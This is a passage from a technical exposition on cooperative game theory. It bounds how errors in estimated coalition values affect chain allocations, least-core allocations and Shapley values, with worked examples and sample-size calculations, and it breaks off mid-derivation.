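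The same calculation appears in research on finding the coalition with the smallest value under a submodular function. Some algorithms for this problem repeatedly compute chain allocations and use them to choose a search direction, so analyzing them with inexact values requires a bound on the error in a chain allocation. Blais, Canonne and colleagues (2016) needed such a bound in *Tolerant Junta Testing and the Connection to Submodular Optimization and Function Isomorphism*, which tests whether a function of many yes-or-no variables depends on only a few of them, because they could only estimate how much influence a set of variables has. They multiply each payment by a weight between 0 and 1 and show that prefix errors of up to δ change the weighted sum by at most 2nδ. El Halabi and Jegelka later bounded the change in the total payment to a coalition S by 2δ|S|.

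Both results follow because no single payment changes by more than 2δ. Counting boundaries improves them, because a coalition's total payment changes by at most (n − 1)δ, and by at most 2δ if its players are consecutive. The accuracy required of the estimates still depends on the number of players. To keep the final error of their algorithm below a chosen limit ε′, El Halabi and Jegelka require estimates accurate to ε′/(8n). By their account, the method of Blais and colleagues needs an accuracy of the order of ε′²/n⁵.

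### Why the guarantee must weaken as players join

The bound of (n − 1)δ is poor when there are many players. With twenty players, keeping all deficits below 1 per cent of the total would require every prefix estimate to be accurate to about 0.05 per cent of the total. No rule that uses the same estimates can guarantee a smaller bound, even if it smooths them before computing the payments, because the estimates are compatible with games that require very different payments.

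Suppose the players know that each of the estimates in the example, 16 and 35, is within 6 of the true value. The following two additive games are consistent with these bounds.

| | {1} | {1,2} | {1,2,3} | Values of players 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates | 16 | 35 | 100 | |
| Game G | 22 | 29 | 100 | 22, 7, 71 |
| Game H | 10 | 41 | 100 | 10, 31, 59 |

Players 1 and 3 can make 93 together in game G, and player 2 can make 31 alone in game H. These values add up to 124, but there is only 100 to share, so under any allocation the deficit of {1,3} in G and the deficit of {2} in H add up to 24. At least one of them is therefore 12 or more, which is (n − 1)δ. The chain allocation from the estimates gives 81 to {1,3} and 19 to player 2, so each deficit is exactly 12.

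The argument works for any number of players. In game G, the true values of S₁, S₃, S₅, … are δ above the estimates, and those of S₂, S₄, S₆, … are δ below. In game H, the reverse holds. Both games keep the correct v(N), and both are additive, with each player worth the difference in value between two successive prefixes.

The odd-numbered players form one group and the even-numbered players the other, so each of the n − 1 boundaries between neighbours separates the two groups. In game G, the error at each boundary adds δ to what the odd-numbered players can make together, so they can make (n − 1)δ more than the chain allocation from the estimates gives them. In game H, the same is true of the even-numbered players. Any other allocation divides the same total, so it gives at least one of the groups no more than the chain allocation does. That group has a deficit of at least (n − 1)δ in one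 of the games.

So when the players have only prefix estimates with errors up to δ, the chain allocation gives the best possible guarantee. Knowing that the game is additive would not allow a better one, because G and H are both additive. If every estimated payment is at least 2δ, knowing that no coalition has a negative value would not allow a better one either, because this is true in both games.

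*Learning the Expected Core of Strictly Convex Stochastic Cooperative Games* (Tran, Ta and colleagues, 2024) uses a pair of games in a similar way for a problem with random values. It shows that if the core has fewer dimensions than the set of all allocations, no finite number of observations is enough to find a core allocation reliably, because two such games can produce almost the same observations but have no core allocation in common. An additive game is the extreme case. If every coalition S is worth |S|, the only core allocation gives each player exactly 1, and any error in dividing the total leaves some player with less than 1.

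Estimates of more coalitions can improve the guarantee. Suppose the players estimate every coalition to within δ and choose an allocation in the least core of the estimated game. An allocation in the true core has no deficit above δ when measured against the estimates, so the one they choose has none above δ either. Measured against the true values, its deficits are at most 2δ, however many players there are. Harris and colleagues prove this for games in general, with the least-core deficit of the true game added to the 2δ. For twenty players, however, this method needs 1,048,574 estimates instead of 19, as well as a way to find the allocation. (If v̂ is itself supermodular and accurate to within δ on all coalitions, its chain allocation has no deficit above δ.)

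### When increasing returns absorb the errors

Additive games are the worst case because their exact payments leave no coalition with a surplus. In the running example, player 2 had a surplus of 10, which covered most of the loss. In games with strongly increasing returns, every coalition has such a surplus if an outsider comes before one of its members in the order.

The *margin* ς is the least amount by which a player's marginal contribution rises when one more player is already in the coalition. With k more players, the contribution rises by at least kς. The margin equals the smallest left side among the local inequalities, so it is 10 in the running example and 0 in an additive game. Tran and colleagues call a game with a positive margin ς-strictly convex.

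To compare the surplus with the errors, we count the *gaps* in a coalition T and call their number r. A gap is an unbroken run of players outside T that comes before some member of T. For example, the coalition {1, 2, 5, 7} has two gaps, {3, 4} and {6}, so r = 2.

Each gap has at most two boundaries, one at each end, and there may be one more after T's last member. The errors therefore reduce T's total share by at most (2r + 1)δ.

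*The surplus.* The member who joins directly after the first gap has at least one outsider ahead of them. Under exact values, this member would get at least ς more than they would add to the earlier members of T alone. The member after the second gap has at least two outsiders ahead and would get at least 2ς more, and so on. T's surplus is therefore at least

ς + 2ς + … + rς = ςr(r + 1)/2.

T's deficit is at most the difference:

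(2r + 1)δ − ςr(r + 1)/2.

Each additional gap adds 2δ to the possible loss, but it also brings more surplus than the gap before it. If ς is at least 2δ, the bound on the deficit is δ for a coalition with no gaps, at most δ for a coalition with one gap, and negative for a coalition with more. So no deficit exceeds δ, regardless of the number of players. This limit cannot be lower for the chain allocation, because a coalition without gaps is a prefix, and a prefix whose value the players underestimate by δ gets exactly δ too little.

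A smaller margin still helps. If ς is at least 2δ/q for some whole number q, the formula is largest at r = q, where it gives

(2q + 1)δ − (q + 1)δ = qδ.

A margin of δ/2, for example, keeps every deficit to at most 4δ, whether there are ten players or a thousand.

Suppose there are ten players and a coalition S is worth |S|(|S| − 1)/90, so all ten together are worth 1. A player who joins k others adds k/45, so the margin is 1/45, or about 0.022. With an error limit of δ = 0.01, the margin is greater than 2δ = 0.02. The following table compares the bounds for several error limits.

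| Largest prefix error δ | Published bound, 2(n − 1)δ | Sharper bound, (n − 1)δ | Bound using the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.010 |
| 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.038 |
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.228 |

In this game, each figure in the last column is attained by some pattern of errors. At δ = 0.02, for instance, errors of −0.02, 0.02 and −0.02 on the first three prefixes reduce the combined share of players 1 and 3 by 0.06, which turns their surplus of 0.022 into a deficit of 0.038.

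These margins are as large as the total allows. If no coalition has a negative value, the player who joins in place i adds at least (i − 1)ς, so v(N) is at least ςn(n − 1)/2. With a total of 1, the margin cannot exceed 2/(n(n − 1)), and the ten-player game reaches that limit. The condition ς ≥ 2δ therefore requires δ to be at most 1/(n(n − 1)), which is about 0.011 for ten players and 0.001 for thirty-two. Larger groups need more accurate estimates, even though the bound on the deficit no longer depends on n.

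### Moving away from the corner

When the values are exact, the chain allocation is a corner of the core, and every prefix gets exactly its value. Tran and colleagues point out that estimating one such corner is therefore not enough to find a core allocation, because the estimate may lie just outside the core. They instead combine estimates of n different corners, which does not require the players to know the margin.

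If the players do know that ς is at least 2δ, they can obtain a core allocation more simply by computing the chain allocation from the estimates and then transferring δ from the last player to the first.

The transfer has the same effect as adding δ to the estimate for every prefix between ∅ and N, since the additions cancel in all payments except the first and the last. The new errors lie between 0 and 2δ. Overestimating a prefix's value raises the payment to its last player and lowers the payment to the next player by the same amount. A coalition can therefore lose money only at the end of a gap, where an outsider comes immediately before a member. With r gaps it loses at most 2rδ, and its surplus is at least ςr(r + 1)/2. When ς ≥ 2δ, the surplus covers the loss, so no coalition has a positive deficit.

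In the ten-player game with errors of up to 0.01, transferring 0.01 from player 10 to player 1 thus removes every deficit. Under exact values, player 1 gets nothing and player 10 gets 0.2, so the transfer takes only a small part of player 10's share.

In the running example, the margin of 10 is slightly less than twice the error limit of 6, so the guarantee does not apply. Transferring 6 from player 3 to player 1 changes the payments from (16, 19, 65) to (22, 19, 59). Players 1 and 2 together now get 41, which is enough, but player 2 is still short by 1.

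The remedy relies on the margin of the true game. The players cannot determine this margin from the prefix estimates, so they have to derive it from the structure of their problem, as they do with supermodularity. This does not help in a runway game with three or more airlines, where the margin is 0. An airline that needs only a short runway adds no cost to any coalition that already needs a longer one, so some marginal contributions do not change as the coalition grows.

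### Negative payments

Estimation can also produce payments that make no sense. If the estimates in the running example were much worse, at 30 for {1} and 26 for {1,2}, the chain rule would pay the players (30, −4, 74). Player 2 would then have to pay 4 to take part, despite making 20 alone.

If no coalition has a negative value, payments computed from exact values are never negative, because each player gets at least what they would make alone. The value of the prefixes therefore never falls along the chain, and a negative payment means the estimates contain an error.

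Harris and colleagues consider games whose values lie between 0 and 1, with v(N) = 1, and their definition of the ε-core admits only payments between 0 and 1. Proposition B.1 bounds the deficits under the chain allocation from v̂ but does not ensure that the payments are in this range. If a payment is negative, the allocation is outside their ε-core, even though no coalition's deficit exceeds ε.

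When v is never negative, the players can repair the estimates before they compute the payments. They replace each estimate with the highest one so far along the chain, counting the 0 for the empty coalition, and cap the result at v(N). In the example, the estimate for {1,2} rises from 26 to 30, and the payments become (30, 0, 70). An estimate of 104 for {1,2} would fall to 100. The repaired estimates never fall along the chain, so no payment is negative, and because the payments add up to v(N), none exceeds it.

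This repair never increases the largest prefix error. Suppose every original estimate is within δ of the truth.

- The repaired estimate for Sᵢ is not too high by more than δ. Every estimate up to that point is at most δ above the true value of its own prefix, and that value is no higher than v(Sᵢ).
- It is not too low by more than δ either. It is at least as high as the original estimate for Sᵢ, unless the cap applies, in which case it equals v(N), which is at least v(Sᵢ).

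All the bounds that depend only on δ therefore still hold, including those that use the margin. If the players make the transfer from the last player to the first and the margin is at least 2δ, their allocation is in the core without the repair, so each player gets at least what they would make alone.

However, the repair can increase the sum of the errors and therefore the published bound. Suppose ten players make 1 together and every smaller coalition makes nothing. The estimates are 0.01 for the first prefix and 0 for the next eight, so the errors add up to 0.01 and the published bound is 0.02. Player 2's payment is −0.01, and the repair raises it to 0 by raising the eight later estimates to 0.01. The errors now add up to 0.09 and the published bound is 0.18, although the repair only moves 0.01 from player 10 to player 2.

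The sharper bound stays at 0.01 in this example, and the repair does not increase it in any game. The repair raises negative payments to 0 and lowers some positive ones by the same total. Since the exact payments are not negative, each raised payment moves closer to the exact one by the full amount of the increase. Lowering the positive payments can move them away from the exact ones by at most the same total, so the sum of the absolute differences does not grow.

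## When the estimate is supermodular, and when neither function is

Airlines that share a runway can make their estimated game supermodular, like their true one, by taking each coalition's cost to be the highest estimated cost among its members. This works however bad the estimates are. If the estimates v̂ are supermodular and reasonably accurate for all coalitions, the chain rule has a much better guarantee than (n − 1)δ, even if the true values v are not supermodular.

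### A supermodular estimate

From here on, δ is the largest error |v̂(S) − v(S)| over all coalitions, not just the prefixes. If v̂ is supermodular, its chain allocation leaves no coalition with a deficit above δ, whatever v is (Harris and colleagues, Proposition B.2).

The proof takes one line. By Shapley's theorem, the chain allocation from v̂ is in the core of v̂, so û(S) ≥ v̂(S) for every coalition S. Therefore

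v(S) − û(S) ≤ v(S) − v̂(S) ≤ δ.

A coalition S can have a deficit only if its own value is underestimated, and the deficit is at most the amount by which v̂(S) falls short of the true value. If v̂(S) is too high, the members of S get at least the inflated amount.

Suppose the players in the running example have the following estimates, none of which is off by more than 4. The smallest left side among the six local inequalities is 36 − 12 − 16 = 8, so v̂ is supermodular. The order 1, 2, 3 gives the allocation (12, 24, 64).

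| Coalition | Estimate | True value | Payment | Deficit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 12 | 10 | 12 | −2 |
| {2} | 16 | 20 | 24 | −4 |
| {3} | 12 | 10 | 64 | −54 |
| {1,2} | 36 | 40 | 36 | **4** |
| {1,3} | 34 | 30 | 76 | −46 |
| {2,3} | 44 | 40 | 88 | −48 |
| {1,2,3} | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The coalition {1,2} has a deficit of exactly 4, so the bound for the chain allocation cannot be lowered.

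The better bound requires the estimates to be accurate off the chain as well as on it. If the true value of {1,3} were 80 instead of 30, the errors on the prefixes would not change, but {1,3} would have a deficit of 4. The true game would no longer be supermodular, so the bounds based on chain errors would not apply.

In the runway game, the estimated cost of a coalition is off by no more than the largest error in an individual estimate. Suppose three airlines need runways that cost 60, 80 and 100. They know the cost of 100 but estimate the others at 66 and 74. If they join in order of runway length, they pay 66, 8 and 26. The first airline overpays by 6, and no coalition overpays by more. With twenty airlines and the same accuracy, the limit would still be 6, whereas (n − 1)δ would be 114.

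With other formulas, errors can accumulate. A bankruptcy game computed from estimated claims is also supermodular, but the value of a single creditor acting alone depends on the sum of all the other creditors' claims. With ten creditors, if each claim may be off by 1, that value may be off by 9.

### Using the surplus in the estimated game

The proof works for every allocation in the core of v̂, so the players can look for one that gives every non-empty coalition smaller than N at least σ more than its estimated value. Then no such coalition has a true deficit above δ − σ.

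One way to do this is to transfer δ from the last player to the first, as in the previous section. This gives the chain allocation that results from raising the estimate by δ for every non-empty coalition smaller than N, which removes all underestimates. With three or more players, raising the estimates lowers the left side by δ in each local inequality that involves the empty coalition or N, and leaves the other inequalities unchanged. So if each of those n(n − 1) inequalities has a left side of at least δ, the raised estimates are still supermodular and the new allocation is in the core of the true game.

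In the example, the smallest left side is 8 and δ is 4. The transfer gives (16, 24, 60), and {1,2} now gets exactly the 40 it can make. The previous section's version of this transfer relied on the margin of the true game, which the players cannot observe. Here they can check the condition using their estimates, but they still need to know δ.

The largest possible σ gives the best guarantee of this kind. In the example it is 20, because the three players must get at least 12 + σ, 16 + σ and 12 + σ out of a total of 100. The allocation (32, 36, 32) achieves σ = 20. Player 2, whose value is underestimated by 4, still gets 16 more than they can make alone, and every other coalition has a larger surplus.

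Maggiorano and colleagues give an algorithm that finds the largest σ exactly for any supermodular game. It starts with a value of σ that is too high and lowers it until suitable payments exist. To test a value, the algorithm sets one player aside. The required surpluses put a lower and an upper limit on the total payment to each coalition of the remaining players. The algorithm tightens these limits by splitting coalitions into parts, then checks that no lower limit exceeds the corresponding upper limit. If none does, Frank's discrete sandwich theorem guarantees that suitable payments exist.

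If the check fails for some coalition, the parts involved give the next value of σ. In the example, with player 3 set aside, players 1 and 2 must together get at least (12 + σ) + (16 + σ). They can get at most 100 − (12 + σ), because player 3 must get at least 12 + σ. Both limits can hold only if σ is at most 20.

The algorithm needs at most 2n − 2 rounds. It uses on the order of n²p² coalition values, where p is the number needed to minimise a submodular function. This is n³ times fewer than the previous method of this type. With the best combinatorial minimisation method that Maggiorano and colleagues cite, p is on the order of n⁵, so the total is on the order of n¹². Ignoring constant factors, this is smaller than 2ⁿ only when there are about 75 or more players. A similar procedure finds the nucleolus using on the order of n³p³ values.

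Maggiorano and colleagues call the largest σ the *least-core value* and allow ε to be negative, as does *Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games* (Kera, Yamauchi and Nagarajan, 2026). *Seeing Through Distractions* (Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera, 2026) requires ε ≥ 0, which is the convention used here. Under that convention, the chain rule already finds a least-core allocation of a supermodular game from n − 1 values, but finding the largest surplus takes more work.

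### When neither function is supermodular

If neither function is supermodular, both cores may be empty, and the players can instead choose an allocation in the least core of v̂. Let ε̂ be the largest deficit under that allocation, measured against the estimates, and let ε* be the smallest value that the largest deficit can take in the true game. Theorem 3.1 of Harris and colleagues bounds the difference between ε̂ and ε*.

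The theorem uses *balanced distributions*, which are ways of drawing a coalition at random so that every player has the same probability μ of belonging to it. If λ_S is the probability of drawing S, then

|ε* − ε̂| ≤ max Σ λ_S |v(S) − v̂(S)|,

where the maximum is over all balanced distributions.

The proof starts with the average deficit. Each player belongs to the random coalition with probability μ, so the expected payment to its members is μv(N) under every allocation. The expected deficit is therefore

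Σ λ_S v(S) − μv(N),

which does not depend on the payments either. The largest deficit is at least the average, so ε* is at least this number for every balanced distribution. By linear programming duality, some balanced distribution gives exactly ε*. In the majority game, drawing each pair with probability 1/3 makes μ equal to 2/3, and the expected deficit is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3, which is the least-core deficit found in the first section.

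Now take a distribution λ* that gives ε* for the true game. For the estimated game, the same distribution gives a lower limit on ε̂:

ε̂ ≥ Σ λ*_S v̂(S) − μ*v(N).

Subtracting this from the corresponding equation for ε* gives

ε* − ε̂ ≤ Σ λ*_S [v(S) − v̂(S)].

Swapping v and v̂ gives a similar bound on ε̂ − ε*. The theorem follows when we replace the differences with their absolute values and the two particular distributions with the worst one.

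The weighted average is never more than δ and can be much less. If the players misjudge only one non-empty coalition S smaller than N, by d, the least-core deficit changes by at most d/2, because no balanced distribution draws S with probability above 1/2. If S is drawn with probability p, each member of S is in the drawn coalition with probability at least p, and each outsider with probability at most 1 − p. A balanced distribution gives every player the same probability of being in the drawn coalition, so p is at most 1/2.

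The proof allows negative payments, but Harris and colleagues define the ε-core with payments between 0 and 1. This makes no difference in monotone games, but in other games the theorem can fail under their definition. Suppose three players make 1 together, the coalitions {1}, {2} and {1,2} also make 1 each, and the rest make nothing. The estimates are correct except for {1} and {2}, which are estimated at 0.7 each. If no payment may be negative, the smallest possible deficit is 0.5 in the true game and 0.2 in the estimated one, a difference of 0.3. The theorem's limit is 0.2, because a balanced distribution draws {1} or {2} with a total probability of at most 2/3, and the error on each is 0.3.

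The theorem also helps with the four companies in the first section, whose estimated game has an empty core. The estimates for company 1 alone and for the other three together are 32 and 88, which add up to 20 more than the total of 100. Drawing each of these two coalitions with probability 1/2 shows that ε̂ is at least 10, and the allocation (22, 34, 30, 14) achieves this bound. So if the true game has a nonempty core, the market study's estimate of at least one of those two values must be too high by 10 or more. The companies may be able to judge whether an error of that size is plausible.

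### How close a least-core allocation comes

Corollary 3.2 is the general form of the 2δ guarantee mentioned in the previous section. Under a least-core allocation of v̂, each coalition gets at least v̂(S) − ε̂, which is at least v(S) − δ − ε̂. No true deficit therefore exceeds ε̂ + δ. By Theorem 3.1, ε̂ is at most ε* + δ, so every true deficit is at most

ε̂ + δ ≤ ε* + 2δ.

The first limit, ε̂ + δ, is more useful in practice because the players know ε̂ once they have solved the problem for v̂.

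The 2δ bound is sometimes reached. Suppose three players are worth 10, 30 and 60 in an additive game, and the estimate for each coalition smaller than N is off by 4.

| Coalition | {1} | {2} | {3} | {1,2} | {1,3} | {2,3} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 10 | 30 | 60 | 40 | 70 | 90 |
| Estimate | 6 | 26 | 64 | 44 | 66 | 86 |

The estimates for {3} and {1,2} add up to 108, so ε̂ is at least 4. It is exactly 4, and the least core of v̂ consists of the allocations that give player 3 60 and player 1 anything from 2 to 18. At each end of this range, a player gets 8 less than they can make alone, although the true game has a core allocation.

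The players therefore need a rule for choosing among least-core allocations. A common rule minimises the sum of the squared payments, which makes the payments as equal as the least core allows. Harris and colleagues call the result the *egalitarian* least core. Here it is (18, 22, 60), which leaves player 2 short by 8, the worst possible outcome. The nucleolus of v̂ is (10, 30, 60), which is in the true core, but only because the estimates for players 1 and 2 happen to be too low by the same amount.

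Kera and colleagues show how much the choice of allocation can matter even when the values are exact. In their six-player game, four players contribute 6, 8, 12 and 14 to any coalition they join, and the other two contribute 5 each. A coalition of exactly the first four also earns a bonus of 60, so it makes 100, while all six together make only 50. Every least-core allocation leaves the worst-off coalitions with a deficit of 30, but the fourth player's share varies. It is 44 in the solution a linear programming solver happened to return, 17.5 under the egalitarian rule and 21.5 under the nucleolus.

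Since the nucleolus is slow to compute, Kera and colleagues propose an approximation, the *entropic least core*. It replaces the largest deficit by a smooth function,

τ log Σ exp(deficit of S / τ),

where τ is a positive number and the sum runs over all non-empty coalitions smaller than N. Exactly one allocation minimises this function, and it approaches the nucleolus as τ falls towards 0. Its largest deficit is within τ log(2ⁿ − 2) of the smallest possible, which is about 13.9τ for twenty players.

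All these methods use the value of every coalition. The linear program for the least core has only n + 1 unknowns, the payments and ε, but it has one inequality for each coalition. Camacho, Gonçalves-Dosantos and Sánchez-Soriano (2025), in *A Linear Programming Approach to Estimate the Core in Cooperative Games*, collect results which suggest that no shortcut works for all games. Deciding whether a game has a core is NP-complete in general, and checking that a given allocation is in the core is coNP-complete, so a fast method for either would also solve many other problems that computer scientists believe to be hard. Shortcuts do exist for some classes of games, including supermodular games.

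### A few wrong estimates in the wrong place

The estimates can be right for almost every coalition and still be badly misleading. Example 3.3 of Harris and colleagues has an even number of players, split into two equal groups, A and B. The true game is the unanimity game of A, so ε* is 0.

The revised paper still defines the estimate as 1 for coalitions that contain A *and* B. Only N contains both, so equal shares would be in the core of v̂ and ε̂ would be 0. To get the paper's figure of 1/2, v̂(S) must be 1 if S contains all of A *or* all of B. Then A and B both have an estimate of 1 and there is only 1 to share, so one of them has an estimated deficit of at least 1/2. Equal shares achieve this bound, so ε̂ is 1/2.

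With "or", the estimates are wrong only for coalitions that contain all of B but not all of A. For 32 players, that is 65,535 of the 4.3 billion coalitions, or about one in 65,500. Yet every least-core allocation of v̂ gives A exactly 1/2, although A can make 1.

Theorem 3.1 allows for this change, but its bound is loose. One balanced distribution gives probability 1/17 to A and to each of the sixteen coalitions that leave out exactly one member of A. The estimates are wrong for all of these except A, so the theorem's bound is at least 16/17. The intermediate step in the proof gives a tighter bound. A distribution that draws A or B with probability 1/2 each gives ε̂, and the estimates are wrong only for B, so the change is at most 1/2.

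The outcome of the chain rule depends on which group joins first.

- *Group A first.* The estimate rises from 0 to 1 when the last member of A joins, and that player gets everything. The true value rises at the same point. All chain errors are 0, and no coalition has a deficit.
- *Group B first.* The last member of B gets everything, and A has a deficit of 1. The estimate is too high by 1 for every prefix from B up to the last one before N, which makes sixteen chain errors of 1. The published bound is 32, while the sharper bound from the previous section is exactly 1.

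The last player to join determines which group is completed first. If that player belongs to A, group B is completed first and one of its members receives the whole value. This happens in half of all orders. Averaging over the orders gives every player 1/32, so A again has a deficit of 1/2.

No rule based on these estimates can guarantee less than 1/2. The estimates are symmetric between the two groups, and they would be wrong for just as many coalitions if B were the indispensable group. Any allocation gives at least one of the groups 1/2 or less. To do better, the players would have to find out which group can succeed alone, and a single correct value, v(B), would be enough.

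### Replacing the estimate by the nearest supermodular function

Players who believe that their game is supermodular can correct estimates that violate the condition. Among supermodular functions with w(∅) = 0 and w(N) = v(N), let w be one that minimizes t, the largest difference between w and v̂ over all coalitions. If v is supermodular, it is a candidate for w and differs from v̂ by at most δ, so t is at most δ and w differs from v by at most 2δ. By Proposition B.2, applied to w, the chain allocation from w leaves no coalition with a deficit above 2δ.

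The argument also gives a limit of δ + t for any true game, supermodular or not. The players know t once they have found w. If t is small, the guarantee is almost as good as it is for a supermodular estimate. If t is larger than the largest error the players thought possible, the true game cannot be supermodular.

The majority game shows the effect of the correction. By symmetry, we can assume that w gives each single player a and each pair b. Supermodularity requires 1 − 2b + a ≥ 0. If w differs from the original values by at most t, then a is at most t and b is at least 1 − t, so t must be at least 1/3. At t = 1/3, w gives each player 1/3 and each pair 2/3, so w is additive. The chain rule then gives equal shares in every order, which lowers the largest deficit from 1 to 1/3.

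The correction can still leave a deficit of 2δ. In the additive example with errors of 4, lowering all six estimates by 4 gives one of the nearest supermodular functions. That function's chain allocation in the order 1, 2, 3 is (2, 38, 60), which leaves player 1 short by 8.

Finding w means solving another linear program, whose unknowns are the values of all coalitions except ∅ and N. Grabisch and Kroupa showed that none of the local inequalities is redundant, so the program must include all of them, almost 50 million for twenty players.

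A least-core allocation of v̂ needs a much smaller program than w does, and its guarantee is at least as good. The chain allocation from w gives every coalition S at least v̂(S) − t, so ε̂ is at most t, and the limit ε̂ + δ is at most t + δ. The advantage of w is that it is supermodular, so the players can use any order or the Shapley value with the same guarantee, and can choose the order after computing w.

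*On Additive Approximate Submodularity* (2020) studies the distance to the nearest submodular function when the inequalities hold up to an additive error. A similar idea gives a correction that needs no linear program. Suppose that no local inequality for v̂ fails by more than κ. Subtract

(κ/2)|S|(n − |S|)

from the estimate for each coalition S. This leaves ∅ and N unchanged and raises the left side of every local inequality by exactly κ, so the result is supermodular. The chain allocation then pays player i the amount

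ûᵢ − (κ/2)(n + 1 − 2i),

which moves money from the first half of the order to the second half. By the same argument as for w, the deficit of a coalition T is at most δ + (κ/2)|T|(n − |T|), and so never more than δ + κn²/8.

Without the correction, the κ term can be twice as large, because each member of T may lose κ for every outsider who joined earlier. The corrected payments need only the n − 1 prefix estimates, but the players must know κ from the structure of their estimates. For ten players the limit is δ + 12.5κ, so the method is useful only if the violations are small.

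Garcia-Segador and colleagues correct the estimates less drastically. Using the squared allowances described in the first section, they find the closest game that has a core, whether or not it is supermodular. Their algorithm requires every coalition's value but handles up to twenty players in a few seconds. In their simulations, the core of the corrected game was more likely to be a single allocation when there were more players, so the players often need no further rule for choosing one.

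If the true game has a core, this correction does not increase the sum of squared errors, so no deficit can exceed the square root of that sum. This bound is good if only a few estimates are wrong. But if every estimate may be off by δ, the bound for twenty players is about 1,024δ, compared with 2δ for the least core.

### Comparing the methods

The choice depends mainly on how many coalitions the players can evaluate. One version of the least core needs fewer evaluations because it solves the linear program for randomly drawn coalitions only. Harris and colleagues report that, ignoring logarithmic factors, a method by Yan and Procaccia needs on the order of n/θ² draws and their own needs about n²/θ. With high probability, at most a fraction θ of coalitions then have an estimated deficit above ε̂. Example 3.3 shows why those coalitions above ε̂ can matter.

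The number of estimates in the following table excludes v(N), which the players know. In the rows that list n − 1, the prefix estimates are enough to compute the payments, but the players must establish the assumptions separately.

| Method | Assumption | Estimates needed | Largest possible deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain rule | v supermodular, prefix errors at most δ | n − 1 | (n − 1)δ |
| Chain rule, then transfer δ from last to first | v supermodular with margin at least 2δ, prefix errors at most δ | n − 1 | 0 |
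| Chain rule | v̂ supermodular, all errors at most δ | n − 1 | δ |
| Chain rule, then transfer δ from last to first | As above, n ≥ 3, and local inequalities involving ∅ or N have left sides of at least δ | n − 1 | 0 |
| Largest guaranteed surplus σ | v̂ supermodular, all errors at most δ | Order of n¹² | δ − σ, or 0 if that is negative |
| Chain rule with the κ correction | Local inequalities for v̂ fail by at most κ, all errors at most δ | n − 1 | δ + κn²/8 |
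| Nearest supermodular function | All errors at most δ | 2ⁿ − 2 | δ + t, which is at most 2δ if v is supermodular |
| Least core of v̂ | All errors at most δ | 2ⁿ − 2 | ε̂ + δ, which is at most ε* + 2δ |
| Least core from random coalitions | All errors at most δ | Order of n/θ² or n²/θ | ε̂ + δ, except for a fraction θ of coalitions |

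## Estimates from random samples

Players who estimate values by repeated observation can choose their error limit δ, but a smaller δ requires more observations. Suppose v is supermodular, the players know v(N) = 1, and no coalition has a negative value. Each observation of a coalition S, such as one month's result from a trial partnership, is an independent random number between 0 and 1 with mean v(S). The players observe each prefix m times and use the average as their estimate.

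Much of the older literature on random values assumes that the players know the probability distribution of every coalition's value. In the models of Charnes and Granot from the 1970s, which Grabisch and Lorenzini survey, the players promise payments before the values are realised and adjust them afterwards. Here the players can learn about the distributions only from their observations.

### How many observations a guarantee needs

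*Hoeffding's inequality* limits how far an average is likely to stray from its mean. For m independent observations between 0 and 1, the probability of an error above δ is at most

2 exp(−2mδ²).

There are n − 1 prefixes to estimate, so the probability that at least one of them is off by more than δ is at most n − 1 times this. To keep that probability down to ρ, the players need

m = ln(2(n − 1)/ρ) / (2δ²)

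observations per prefix. The chain allocation then leaves no coalition with a deficit above (n − 1)δ. If the players want no deficit above ε, they have to set δ = ε/(n − 1), which gives

m = (n − 1)² ln(2(n − 1)/ρ) / (2ε²).

If there are ten players and the deficit must be at most 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence, δ is 0.1/9, or about 0.011, and m is about 23,800 observations per prefix. The total for the nine prefixes is about 214,500. With twenty players, m would be about 120,000.

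A known margin also reduces the number of observations needed. In the ten-player game with a margin of 1/45, the bound that uses the margin allows δ = 1/30, so about 2,650 observations per prefix are enough.

### Why random errors do less harm

The figure of 23,800 is cautious because it allows for the worst case, in which every error is as large as possible and the signs alternate along the chain. This case is very unlikely if the errors on different prefixes are independent.

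The largest loss that any coalition suffers is half the sum of the absolute changes in the payments. A random number between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4, so the error on each prefix has a variance of at most 1/(4m). Most payments depend on two prefix errors and therefore have a variance of at most 1/(2m). The first and last players' payments depend on only one. Since the mean absolute change is at most the standard deviation, the expected worst deficit is at most

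½ [(n − 2)/√(2m) + 1/√m].

For ten players this is 3.33/√m, which falls to 0.1 at about 1,100 observations per prefix.

Part of the gap between 1,100 and 23,800 comes from comparing an average with a 95 per cent guarantee. If the expected worst deficit is 0.1, the actual one may well be higher. But the guarantee itself can also be improved when the errors are independent. A coalition with b boundaries loses a sum of b independent errors, some added and some subtracted. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to the whole sum, limits the probability of a loss above ε to exp(−2mε²/b). For ten players, there are 2 × C(9, b) coalitions with b boundaries, where C(9, b) is the number of ways to choose b of the nine places. With ε = 0.1, the limits for all 1,022 coalitions add up to 5 per cent at about 2,900 observations per prefix.

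Assuming that errors on different prefixes are independent reduces the figure from 23,800 to 2,900, and settling for an average accounts for the rest of the reduction. The larger figure is still useful when these errors are related, for instance because the same bad month affected several trials. It requires independence only among the observations of each prefix.

Even with independent errors, the number of observations needed per prefix grows roughly with the square of n. A coalition chosen in advance would need fewer, because its gains and losses at different boundaries tend to cancel. With 1,100 observations per prefix, the loss of a coalition with nine boundaries has a standard deviation of at most 0.045. The worst-off coalition loses more because it consists of exactly the players whose shares the errors happened to reduce.

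### Averaging over all orders

The Shapley value, which averages marginal contributions over all orders, is in the core when the coalition values are exact. With estimated values, a coalition's deficit is therefore at most its loss from the errors, and averaging reduces that loss. The bound derived here is a new calculation rather than a published result, so all the steps are shown.

Let δ now be the largest error on any coalition, where the error on S is e(S) = v̂(S) − v(S). Kera and colleagues group the terms of the Shapley value by coalition. If S has k members, v(S) has weight 1/[k·C(n, k)] in each member's payment and −1/[(n − k)·C(n, k)] in each outsider's payment. Overestimating v(S) therefore moves money from the outsiders to the members.

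Take a coalition T with t members, and let X be the number of them who belong to S. Adding the weights for the members of T shows that the error on S changes T's total payment by

e(S) × n(X − kt/n) / [k(n − k)·C(n, k)].

A coalition of size k contains kt/n members of T on average. If S contains exactly this many, its error has no effect on T.

To bound the effect of all the coalitions of size k together, imagine drawing one of them at random. This is the same as drawing k players without replacement, so X has mean kt/n and variance

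k(n − k)t(n − t) / [n²(n − 1)].

The average distance of X from its mean is at most the square root of the variance. The coalitions of size k can therefore change T's total by at most

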